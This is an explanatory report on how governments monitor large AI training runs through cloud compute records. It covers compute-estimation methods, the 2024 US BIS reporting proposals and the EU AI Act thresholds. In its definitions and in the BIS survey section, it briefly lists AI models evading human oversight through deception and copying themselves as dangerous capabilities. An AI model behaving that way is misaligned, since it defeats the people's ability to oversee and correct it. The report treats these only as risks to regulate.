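# Monitoring large dual-use AI models trained on rented cloud computing

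## How models are trained on rented chips, and the three decisions in monitoring them

Large AI models are trained in data centres, which are buildings that hold thousands of specialised chips and the power, cooling and network links to run them together. These buildings are expensive, so many AI developers rent chips in someone else's. This service is called infrastructure as a service (IaaS), and the companies that sell it are called compute providers. They include Microsoft, Amazon and Google, as well as smaller firms that mainly rent out AI chips. A compute provider knows who pays it and how much computing power each customer has used. Since 2023, this information has been of interest to governments that want early notice of models that could help with serious harm, chiefly cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. Anyone monitoring training this way has to decide whether a customer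 is training a large model, whether that model has dangerous capabilities, and how to respond given the model and the customer.

### What a developer rents

The provider owns and maintains the servers and the network. Customers pay by the second or hour for on-demand machines and by the day or month for reserved ones. Each server holds ordinary processors, which coordinate the work, and several AI accelerators (mostly graphics processing units, or GPUs), which do the arithmetic. Thousands of chips can work on one model only because fast links join the servers into a cluster.

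Providers differ in how much of the software they control. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of what compute providers could do for regulators, describes two arrangements for a customer that has a server to itself. The provider can run its own software, called a hypervisor, underneath the customer's and use it to configure the network and manage the machine. Or it can hand over a "bare metal" server, on which the customer is responsible for all the software, though the provider still controls the network. In a managed training service, at the opposite end from bare metal, the provider sets up the cluster, schedules the jobs and replaces machines that fail, and the customer brings the code and the data.

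US rules treat both as IaaS products. The definition comes from Executive Order 13984, which the White House issued in January 2021 to deal with foreign hackers who used American servers. An IaaS product supplies processing, storage, networks or similar resources on which customers can run software of their choice, including operating systems (Federal Register, 2021). It may be "unmanaged", meaning the provider only has to keep it available, or "managed", meaning the provider also handles some of the configuration or maintenance. A website that lets people query a finished model is not an IaaS product, because its users cannot run their own software on it.

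Some of the largest developers use their own data centres or rent from a close partner. When a developer uses its own data centre, no independent company holds records of the work, and Heim and colleagues suggest that regulators may need whistleblower schemes or direct inspections there.

### One training step

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. Before training, the developer splits the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The training run then repeats one step many times.

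In the forward pass, the chips take a batch of text, push it through the layers of the model and produce, at each position, a probability for every possible next token. The software compares this with the token that really came next. The usual measure of error, the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token: close to zero if the model was nearly sure of it, large if the model thought it unlikely. In the backward pass, the chips work from the last layer to the first and compute how the loss would change if each weight were slightly larger. These numbers form the gradient. Then comes the weight update, which moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest form:

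new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

A run over 15 trillion tokens takes a million such steps if each batch has 15 million tokens. Each chip usually handles part of the batch, part of the model or both, so the chips have to exchange results within every step and pool their gradients before the weights can change.

Inference, which means running a finished model, uses only the forward pass. There is no known right answer to measure the error against, so there is no gradient and the weights don't change. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) note in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that a cluster used for inference needs a constant flow of internet traffic to serve its users, while a training cluster typically reads data stored on site.

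Training and inference are less distinct than they used to be. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempts at a problem and a grader scores them before the weights change, so much of the computation in such a training run is inference. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, give this as one reason the stages of a model's life have become harder to tell apart.

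### Two ways to count the computation

The size of a training run is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it takes. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. There are two ways to estimate the size of a run.

One starts from the model. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass costs about twice as much, because the chips need one set of derivatives for the weights and another for the values that pass between layers. That adds 4, so that

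C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training computation, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The formula leaves out some of the computation used to relate each token to the others in a text, which grows with the length of the text. This omission is small for most models. Erben and colleagues checked it on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, where the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 and a detailed count gives 4.06 × 10^25, a gap of about 6%. Training mainly on texts of more than 100,000 tokens would need the detailed count. In a "mixture of experts" model, which uses only part of its parameters on any one token, N should be the number used per token, not the total.

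The other estimate starts from the machines:

C = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the figure on the manufacturer's data sheet. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the run achieves, which is always well under 100% because the chips spend time waiting for data to move and for one another. Nvidia's H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second. A run that uses 10,000 such chips at 40% utilisation for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) performs about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

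Monitoring depends on who holds the inputs. The number of chips, their type and the hours of use are on the provider's invoices, and Heim and colleagues judge that customers would find these records very hard or impossible to falsify. The parameter count and the number of tokens are in the customer's code and data, which providers do not normally inspect, so only the customer knows them, and it may regard them as trade secrets. The customer can also measure utilisation exactly. The provider can sometimes read utilisation from the machines, more easily when it manages them than when it rents them out as bare metal. Otherwise it has to infer utilisation from signs such as power draw, or assume a value.

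Language-model training usually achieves between 20% and 60% utilisation, according to Erben and colleagues, so the estimate in the example ranges from 1.7 × 10^25 to 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The number format also matters because many chips work about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in the 16-bit arithmetic that has been standard for training. A provider that knows neither the utilisation nor the format could estimate anywhere from 1.7 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP for the same invoice. With better information, the methods agree well. Erben and colleagues cite earlier work in which the two methods' estimates differed by at most a factor of two, even when researchers had to guess some inputs.

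A more basic problem is that an invoice only measures how much computing a customer could have done. The 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in the example might have gone to one large training run, to five training runs of the 70-billion-parameter model with some left over, or to three months of answering users' questions. The provider's figure is therefore most useful as an upper limit on how much training a customer did. It can rule out the many customers who never had enough computing power to train a large model, but someone has to investigate the few that remain.

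The developer's figure also has a weakness, because someone must decide what to count. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either method if the estimate is accurate to within 30%. They include the computation spent on generating private synthetic data (text that one model writes to train another), even for samples the developer discarded, and exclude tests of the finished model and failed experiments. Erben and colleagues lean against counting synthetic data, partly because an auditor can hardly tell which texts a model wrote, though they concede that the preamble to the EU's AI Act lists it. The formula 6 × N × D omits this computation unless the developer adds it separately. The hardware method can count too much, because it includes everything that ran on the chips and doesn't show what each operation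 was for.

### Which models count as dual-use

Size alone does not make a model dangerous. The US government's attempt to say which models are came in Executive Order 14110, signed by President Biden on 30 October 2023 and printed in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Under the order, a dual-use foundation model is one whose developer trained it on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from the data itself, as in next-token prediction, without human labels). It has at least tens of billions of parameters and works across a wide range of contexts. And it performs at a high level, or would after easy modification, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The order names three such capabilities:

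- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful offensive cyber operations, by automatically finding and exploiting weaknesses in a wide range of targets;
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

The words "such as" introduce the list, so other risks could also qualify. A model still meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards to stop users from accessing the dangerous abilities. This fits the clause on easy modification, because someone who holds the weights may be able to remove the safeguards.

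The conditions require very different kinds of evidence. A developer knows the breadth of its data and the number of parameters before training starts. Only testing can show whether the model performs well at dangerous tasks, and the definition gives no test or pass mark. A compute provider normally cannot check any of the conditions from its own records.

President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which also explains the order's 2026 successor, Executive Order 14409. The newer order creates a category of "covered frontier models" and is meant to widen voluntary oversight of them without a licensing scheme.

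### The three decisions

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls within the US Commerce Department, tightened its limits on the sale of advanced chips to China. Alongside the rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (BIS 2023), it asked the public how to deal with the development of large dual-use models through infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, replied that BIS was pursuing two separate aims (CSET 2024). The first, keeping Chinese companies from using controlled chips in foreign data centres, was a narrow matter of export control. The second, monitoring dangerous models built by anyone, was much broader and would require BIS to make three decisions: how to identify the development of a large model, how to determine whether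 the model has capabilities of concern, and whether to act further given the model and the end user. CSET said it had no detailed recommendations and could only list the difficulties.

CSET thought a compute threshold was imperfect but probably the best available tool for identifying large models. BIS could require providers to look for any use of computing power above a set amount. A threshold set too low would flag more models than officials could review, while one set too high would miss smaller models that still have capabilities of concern. Even a well-chosen threshold would become outdated, because developers have strong commercial reasons to get the same result from less computation. Developers can also spread a training run over several data centres, or over several providers so that none of them sees an amount above the threshold. CSET does not discuss another problem, which follows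 from the arithmetic above. A rule that screens for heavy use will also catch large inference services, so the provider still has to establish that the customer is training a model.

CSET thought capabilities would be harder to judge. A developer may train a model in several rounds, each above the threshold, and the dangerous ability may not appear until the last. A single check at the moment of detection could therefore clear a model that later becomes dangerous. Many of these abilities also depend on how people use the model, and are discovered only during extensive red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw out harmful behaviour) or even afterwards. CSET also knew of no standard definition of "capabilities of concern". Executive Order 14110, issued eleven weeks earlier, gave three examples, but they fell well short of a standard that an official could apply.

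CSET suggested that BIS could avoid these difficulties by treating every large model alike and basing the response on who the end user is. A large model from a company headquartered in China might warrant more concern than one from a British company. This approach is easier to administer, but it gives up much of the broader aim, since a dangerous model from a trusted country would pass. It also depends almost entirely on knowing who the customer is. Elsewhere in the same comment, CSET warns that Chinese entities may disguise their identity or location, and that any restriction on them would depend heavily on how well providers verify their customers.

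CSET suggested that the response begin with notification alone: the provider tells BIS when it identifies a model of concern. BIS could use that period to adjust the threshold and work with providers to fix problems before identification had more serious consequences. It might later require developers of such models to meet standardised testing and evaluation requirements, which did not yet exist in January 2024. Because the finished model could still spread after training, CSET also proposed that BIS consider requiring a licence to export, re-export or transfer the weights.

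## The 2024 US proposals to have large training runs reported

In 2024 BIS proposed two rules to give the US government notice of large training runs. The January proposal would require compute providers to report on their foreign customers, and the September proposal would require American developers and the American owners of very large clusters to report on themselves. Both were still proposals when President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 in January 2025.

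### From hackers to training runs

The January proposal grew out of an effort to stop foreign hackers, which had little to do with AI. The hackers rented American servers to steal data and spy, then moved to other servers before investigators could catch up. Some bought through foreign resellers that might not keep track of who their customers were. President Trump (2021) responded on his last full day in office by signing *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, usually known as Executive Order 13984. It directed the Commerce Department to make providers verify their foreign customers, and to create "special measures" for cutting off abusers. The order gave the department 180 days to propose the special measures, but BIS took three years.

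By then Executive Order 14110 had added duties to report foreign customers who train certain large models and to make foreign resellers verify identities. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) combines the instructions from both orders. Both draw on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president powers over foreign transactions during a declared emergency. The reporting duty covers only foreign customers.

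The duties would fall on any "US person" that offers IaaS, including American resellers. BIS estimated that they would affect between 25 and 1,837 businesses. The upper figure includes all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers because BIS didn't know how many of them resell computing.

### Identifying the customer

Each provider would write its own customer identification programme, suited to its size and risks but subject to minimum requirements. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider would collect the customer's name, address, source of payment, email address and telephone number, and ask where the customer will use the service. It would also log the IP addresses the customer connects from. A corporate customer would have to name its beneficial owners, meaning the individuals who exercise substantial control over it or own at least 25% of it. The provider would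 then check identities, through documents or by other means, until it had a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was.

American customers are exempt from verification only if all their beneficial owners are also American, and the provider must take reasonable care to establish this. Without the ownership condition, a foreign developer could avoid the rule by setting up an American company to rent the chips.

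The programme would also have to set out when the provider will refuse, restrict, close or more closely monitor an account after verification fails. Providers would keep the records for two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it. Every year they would certify their programmes to BIS and state how many foreign accounts they had failed to verify. In the certification, they would also describe the tools they use to detect a training run that could produce a model of concern. The proposal sets no minimum standard for these tools, although BIS could recommend changes after assessing a provider's compliance.

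A provider could get an exemption from the identification programme by running an approved scheme to deter abuse of its servers. It would still have to report training runs, which is awkward because a report must contain much of the identity information that an exempt provider need not have collected.

Foreign resellers are largely outside American jurisdiction, so BIS proposed to reach them through their American suppliers. A provider could not sell to a foreign reseller unless the reseller ran an identification programme of the same standard, and would have to give BIS a copy of any reseller's programme within ten days of a request. If evidence showed that a reseller was not following its programme, the provider would have to take steps to close the account. It would have to end the relationship within 30 days if it knew the reseller had not fixed the problem. BIS could not estimate how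 many foreign resellers there were, because only the providers know.

### The event that triggers a report

A provider must report when it has "knowledge" of a transaction, by or for a foreign person, that results or could result in someone training a large AI model that has "potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity".

A model can meet this description in two ways. The first is to have the technical conditions of a dual-use foundation model, or other "technical parameters of concern", and be able to aid or automate some part of a cyberattack. The definition's examples include finding software vulnerabilities, tricking people into giving up access, choosing targets and spreading disinformation. A model that could help only with biological weapons would not qualify this way. The second is to meet technical conditions that BIS would publish later, which might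 include a threshold for pre-training computation. A model that meets those conditions counts automatically. The law firm Morrison Foerster thought the definition could capture all sufficiently large models (*BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*).

A provider could not readily apply the descriptive part before training began. An untrained model has no capabilities to test, and the customer's plans give little more than its size and perhaps the kind of training data.

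In one of BIS's examples, an American company agrees to train a model for a foreign client, and the specifications fall short of the definition. After training starts, the company learns more about the model's capabilities and has reason to believe that the model will meet the definition, so the transaction becomes reportable. But this company is training the model itself. Providers that only rent out the machines would rarely learn this much about a model, so in practice they would have had to rely on the technical conditions, which BIS had not yet written.

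The word "could" makes the trigger very broad, since almost any large rental of AI chips could result in training, but the knowledge requirement narrows it. BIS took its definition of knowledge from export control, where it includes awareness of a high probability. Officials can infer that awareness from wilful avoidance of the facts, so a provider couldn't protect itself by deliberately ignoring the evidence. The text sets no standard for how thoroughly a provider must investigate. BIS listed no warning signs that would create a presumption that a foreign customer was training a covered model, and asked the public which ones should.

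### One customer, from sign-up to report

An invented company, Lindqvist AI of Stockholm, applies in March for an account with an American provider. It gives its registered name, address and payment details, and names its founder, who owns 40% of the company. The provider checks the Swedish company register and the founder's passport, and opens the account. For three months Lindqvist runs small experiments, which nobody has to report.

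Suppose a customer orders 30,000 H100 chips on 3 June for 100 days, starting on 1 July. It tells the provider that it will train a model with 400 billion parameters on 43 trillion tokens, which would take about 1.03 × 10^26 operations (6 × parameters × tokens). If BIS had set its technical condition at 10^26 operations, the figure in its September proposal, the provider would now know of a covered transaction and have 15 calendar days to report it. The report would be due on 18 June, 13 days before training starts.

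The report would repeat most of the identity information, including the beneficial owner and the log of internet addresses. About the training run it would give:

- the estimated number of operations;
- the expected start and completion dates;
- information on training practices, including the model of chip;
- the policies for storing the finished weights securely and controlling access to them;
- any security incident in the past four years that led to unauthorised access to model weights or source code, or to other major damage.

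The provider would have to get some of this from Lindqvist, so BIS's estimate of 20 minutes per report seems low. The list doesn't include the model's intended use or any test of its abilities. BIS could ask for more, and the provider would have 15 days to answer.

If Lindqvist had bought the same computing power through a Danish reseller, the reseller would have had until 18 June to report to the provider, and the provider would have had until 3 July to file with BIS, by which time training would already have started.

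The case is harder if Lindqvist orders the chips without disclosing its plans. At the 20% to 60% utilisation typical of language-model training, the provider would estimate between 0.5 × 10^26 and 1.6 × 10^26 operations, which could fall on either side of the threshold. Even that estimate assumes the chips are training a model. A cautious provider would ask, or file a report anyway, because the penalties give it a strong reason to over-report. The maximum civil penalty is $250,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, so a missed report on a $150 million order could cost $300 million. Wilful violations could bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

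### What BIS could do with a report

The reporting section does not authorize anyone to stop Lindqvist's training run. The January proposal's approach to training runs is therefore close to CSET's suggestion, made earlier that month, to start with notification only.

The proposal includes a power to restrict accounts, which comes from the older order on hackers. The Secretary of Commerce could forbid accounts, or attach conditions to them, for a foreign person with a pattern of using American IaaS for malicious cyber activity or of selling it to others who do. The same restrictions could apply to people in a foreign country where a significant number of customers or resellers do either. Before choosing a measure, the Secretary would have to consult other departments and weigh the effects on American providers and legitimate business. Providers would then have at least 180 days to comply,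 so a 100-day training run could finish before a measure took effect. Each measure would lapse after 365 days unless the Secretary extended it. Training a dangerous model would not be sufficient grounds for a measure, because the Secretary's finding has to concern malicious cyber activity.

BIS could also have acted less directly, through its assessments of providers. It could have recommended measures against the risk that foreigners would train covered models on a provider's machines, or sent a transaction for review under the Commerce Department's separate powers over information technology deals. The reporting section itself would have cut off only those customers that were foreign resellers and failed to comply with its requirements. Their American suppliers would have had to suspend service until the resellers gave adequate assurances.

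### Self-reporting by developers and cluster owners

BIS published its other proposal in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government collect information on whether American industry can supply the national defence. BIS argued that makers of military equipment and security software would need to build dual-use models into their products, so the government had to know who was developing such models and whether the models were reliable and secure against attack. The government also wanted to prepare for hostile states or groups using them.

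The trigger is much simpler than in the January proposal. An American company or individual would have to notify BIS of any training run of more than 10^26 operations, regardless of the model's capabilities. So would anyone who acquires or builds a cluster with a theoretical peak of more than 10^20 operations per second and network links faster than 300 gigabits per second. Reaching that peak would take about 100,000 H100s running at their 16-bit speed. Each quarterly notice would cover plans for the following six months. A run planned well in advance would therefore appear in a notice at least three months before it started, while a report under the January proposal might arrive only days before.

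The notice is a short email. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. The questions would have to cover:

- current and planned training, and how the company protects it from interference;
- who owns and holds the weights, and how the company protects them;
- the results of red-teaming, along with any measures the company has taken to meet safety objectives.

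BIS was interested in tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software vulnerabilities, or copy itself. The proposal did not require companies to run any of these tests, so a developer that had done little testing would have few results to report. After notifying BIS, a company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting.

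This arrangement avoids the main difficulty of the January trigger, because the developer can count operations before training and discusses capabilities once there are results. BIS expected no more than 15 companies to exceed the thresholds at the time and estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total. It planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequences, for which Executive Order 14110 set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations.

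### What each proposal would reveal, and whom it would miss

Answers under the September proposal would have given BIS far more information about a model, but all of it would have come from the developer, which has reasons to present its tests and security favourably. Reports under the January proposal would have come from a separate company that holds billing records but knows little about the model beyond its probable size.

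The two sources could seldom have been checked against each other, because the proposals cover largely different developers. The table shows this for a training run above 10^26 operations, on the assumption that BIS had adopted this figure in January too.

| Who trains, and where | January proposal | September proposal |
|---|---|---|
| American developer, own data centre | No report | Developer reports |
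| American-owned developer, chips rented from an American provider | No report | Developer reports |
| Foreign developer, chips rented from an American provider | Provider reports | No report on the training run |
| Foreign developer, through a foreign reseller of American IaaS | Reseller reports to the provider, which reports to BIS | No report on the training run |
| Foreign developer, chips rented from an American provider's foreign subsidiary | No report, unless the subsidiary resells American IaaS | No report |
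| Foreign developer, foreign-owned chips abroad | No report | No report |

The September proposal would require the owner of a very large American cluster to tell BIS where it is and how powerful it is, but not what a tenant, such as a foreign developer, runs on it. A foreign developer could also pass 10^26 operations on a smaller cluster. Lindqvist's 30,000 chips are less than a third of the cluster threshold and could do so in 100 days.

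BIS deliberately excluded foreign subsidiaries. Several companies and groups had told it that including them would go beyond Executive Order 13984, which concerns threats from American IaaS products, and BIS agreed. For example, an American cloud company's subsidiary that is incorporated in Singapore and sells computing from its own data centre there would not have to identify its customers or report their training.

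### Comments and replies

The Bureau of Industry and Security had heard that objection among the 21 comments on a preliminary notice of September 2021 about how to carry out Executive Order 13984. Those comments shaped the January text, but they concerned hackers and customer identification, and came two years before Executive Order 14110 created the duty to report training.

Some commenters doubted that identity checks would work, since capable hackers know how to evade them. BIS went ahead with the checks, as the order required. Most commenters wanted BIS to weigh the costs, and several asked for flexible rules instead of a fixed procedure. BIS agreed to be flexible and let each provider design its own programme. It also dropped the idea of collecting national identity numbers, which it now considered unduly burdensome. Its estimates of the total annual cost still ranged from about $270,000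 to $171.7 million.

Commenters disagreed about exemptions. Many hoped that providers with good security practices could avoid the new costs, while others thought that any exemption would defeat the purpose of the order. BIS kept the exemption but made it conditional on a programme to detect and respond to abuse. Some commenters asked BIS to respect European and Californian data protection law, while others wanted law enforcement to regain access to internet registration data that European law had made harder to obtain. BIS replied that the information it wanted either was unprotected or fell within existing exceptions.

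Commenters warned that foreign customers would move to providers outside the US if the US government could cut off their accounts. BIS answered only that it had tried to keep the costs to American business low. A foreign developer that wants to keep a training run private could also move, if it can find enough chips elsewhere.

Comments closed on 29 April 2024 for the January proposal and on 11 October for the September one. Agencies normally answer comments when they issue a final rule, but BIS had issued neither rule by 20 January 2025. It had therefore given no such answer to submissions like the twelve pages that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) filed on the January proposal's closing date.

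### After the rescission of Executive Order 14110

The rescission of Biden's order removed the instruction behind the training reports in both proposals. BIS had already collected some information through a mandatory survey, again under the Defense Production Act. It sent the survey on 26 January 2024, three days before it published the January proposal, to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use models. The September rule would have made this reporting an ongoing requirement. The Act did not depend on the order, so the government could still legally ask such questions.

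The customer identification part of the January proposal rested on Executive Order 13984, which Trump did not rescind when he rescinded Biden's order. *Taking Additional Steps with Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, a 2025 White House message to Congress, lists Executive Order 13984 among the orders that amended the national emergency over cyberattacks. The message does not establish whether the order was still in force in December 2026, or whether the Commerce Department ever formally withdrew the two proposals. BIS addressed rented computing again in November 2026 with a rule on remote access to advanced chips.

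## The 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds as a test of size and danger

BIS never finalised its reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, but the European Union has applied a lower one, 10^25, since August 2025 under its 2024 AI Act. The company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market must report it, wherever the training took place. The Act calls this company the model's "provider", a term that here does not mean the compute provider, which rents out the chips and has no part in the procedure.

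### How the EU rule works

The Act sorts general-purpose models into two tiers. In its guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission generally counts a model as "general-purpose", the lower tier, if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can produce language, or images or video from text. A model that can only transcribe speech doesn't qualify, even if its training took 10^24 FLOP.

The upper tier is for models with "systemic risk". Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of the Act, a model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative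 or after an alert from a scientific panel.

Developers in the upper tier must test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the machines that hold it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines confirms that these duties also apply to developers who release their models' weights openly.

*Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Developers reserve chips long in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before the main training run starts. Lindqvist AI, the invented Swedish company that planned a run of 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP, would have to notify by 17 June if it settled on its plan on 3 June and meant to sell the model in the EU. Its notice would give the estimate to two significant figures,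 1.0 × 10^26, and explain the method. The guidelines don't require it to say whose chips it will rent. A developer whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep counting compute, because any it later uses on the model adds to the same total.

### What goes into the total

The guidelines tell developers to include, as a general rule, all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. The main cases are these:

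| Computation | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, and later fine-tuning by the same developer | Yes |
| Writing private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Training other weights that the developer merges into the model or starts from | Yes |
| Writing synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the stronger model from which this one learns (distillation) | No |
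| Training helper models, such as those that score answers in reinforcement learning | No |
| Testing and red-teaming | No |
| Failed experiments that only taught the staff something | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

Every operation counts equally whatever the number format, so a developer can't lower its total by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic. Publishing its synthetic data could lower the total, though few companies would want to give that data away.

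When another company modifies a finished model, the Commission treats that company as the developer of a new model only if the modification took more than a third of the original training computation. For an original of 6 × 10^25 FLOP, that means more than 2 × 10^25. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the limit for modifying a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently use that much computation. It reasons that the original developer can't reasonably foresee the effects of larger changes, which implies that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller ones. That is a lot to ask of a company that has released its weights to the public, because anyone can then fine-tune the model for hacking with a tiny fraction of the computation the limit allows.

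### Contesting the presumption

A developer can argue in its notification that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. It would usually argue that the model is not among the most advanced. The developer carries the burden of proof and should supply benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training hasn't finished. The Commission also strongly advises it to describe the architecture, the data and the training methods. The Commission considers how far the model exceeds 10^25, so Lindqvist, at ten times that threshold, would start with a weak case.

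As under Executive Order 14110, a developer cannot use safeguards to avoid its duties, because the Commission regards the underlying risk as still present. Those duties continue while the Commission considers the developer's arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when it informs the developer, who must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

The test changes over time because it compares a model with "the most advanced models". The Commission says that this phrase refers to no fixed level of ability, so a model that belonged in the upper tier in 2024 might reasonably be removed from it in 2026, even if it is just as dangerous as before.

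### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year the Commission could classify models but not punish anyone. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, order a developer to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum for developers with a turnover above €500 million. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

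The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information under the EU AI Act on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set concerned security, independent testing and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission didn't name the recipients, though one of its vice-presidents reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

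The evaluation unit had only 36 staff just before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations that urged the Commission to use those powers early, said regulators should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). A threshold that covers too many models makes that focus harder.

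### The line at 10^26 in American law

Executive Order 14110 set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. The order has been revoked, but two states have kept the threshold. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who trains such a model has some duties, such as reporting critical safety incidents to the state. Heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only if the developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act, amended in 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and combines the same compute and revenue thresholds.

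In California the threshold is part of the definition, so a developer can't rebut it and officials can't add a smaller model that turns out to be dangerous. From 2027, a state department must review the threshold every year and advise the legislature, which alone can change it.

### The argument for a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler give the fullest defence of these thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (2024). They start from scaling laws, which are measured relationships between the computation used to train a model and its error in predicting text. More computation lowers the error, and models with lower error tend to have more capabilities. A more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it. It will probably also have more users who rely on it more heavily, so its failures would do more harm.

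Training computation also has practical advantages as a measure. A developer can estimate it before training, when no one can yet test the model. The calculation takes little effort, and outsiders such as compute providers can check it without seeing trade secrets. Because computation tracks the cost of training, a high threshold spares small companies. The threshold is also fairly hard to evade, since a developer that cuts computation to stay below it will generally get a weaker model.

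Heim and Koessler call computation a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. They therefore argue that crossing a threshold should lead to notification and testing, and that the safeguards required of the developer should depend on the test results. They would allow precautionary safeguards based on computation alone if regulators can lift them later.

Much of the criticism of thresholds overlooks this limited claim. A filter that catches some harmless models is not a serious problem, because the result is some extra paperwork and testing. Missing a dangerous model is worse, because a model below the threshold may get no scrutiny at all.

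### Efficiency moves models below the line

As CSET warned, better training methods make a fixed threshold outdated. Suppose that efficiency triples every year. A capability that took 10^26 FLOP then takes

10^26 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP

after three years, which is below even the EU's line. It would drop below 10^25 after about 25 months.

The true rate is uncertain. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, used evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how quickly the computation needed for a given performance falls. They found that it halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. An earlier OpenAI study of image recognition had found a halving time of 16 months. The choice makes a large difference:

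| Halving time | Efficiency gain per year | What took 10^26 FLOP takes, after three years | Months until it takes 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 months | 1.7 times | 2.1 × 10^25 | 53 |
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 47 |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 4.4 × 10^24 | 27 |
| 7.6 months | 3 times | 3.7 × 10^24 | 25 |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 6.8 × 10^23 | 17 |

At the slowest of these rates, training the model three years later would still take enough computation to exceed the EU's threshold. At the fastest, a developer could train it with less than a tenth of the computation that triggers a notification. These rates apply to predicting text or recognising images, and the computation needed for a dangerous skill, such as finding software vulnerabilities, may not fall at the same speed.

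One well-documented case suggests that the problem is real. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that its V3 model uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Those figures imply about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, a third of the EU's threshold. DeepSeek then turned V3 into R1 with further training that used far less compute than the original run. In January 2025, R1 rivalled OpenAI's reasoning model o1 on mathematics and programming tests. The Commission could have designated such a model under the rules that began to apply in August 2025, but the model's training compute would have been too low to trigger the presumption.

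Heim and Koessler answer the efficiency objection by arguing that efficiency improves gradually and that these gains are not a way of evading the rule. That seems right for the first model to reach a new level of ability, which will usually come from a company that spends heavily. The threshold can catch that model and give regulators time to study it before others can match it while staying under the threshold. If efficiency triples each year, a model trained at the American threshold of 10^26 operations could be matched at the EU's threshold of 10^25 about two years later.

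### Capability gained after pre-training

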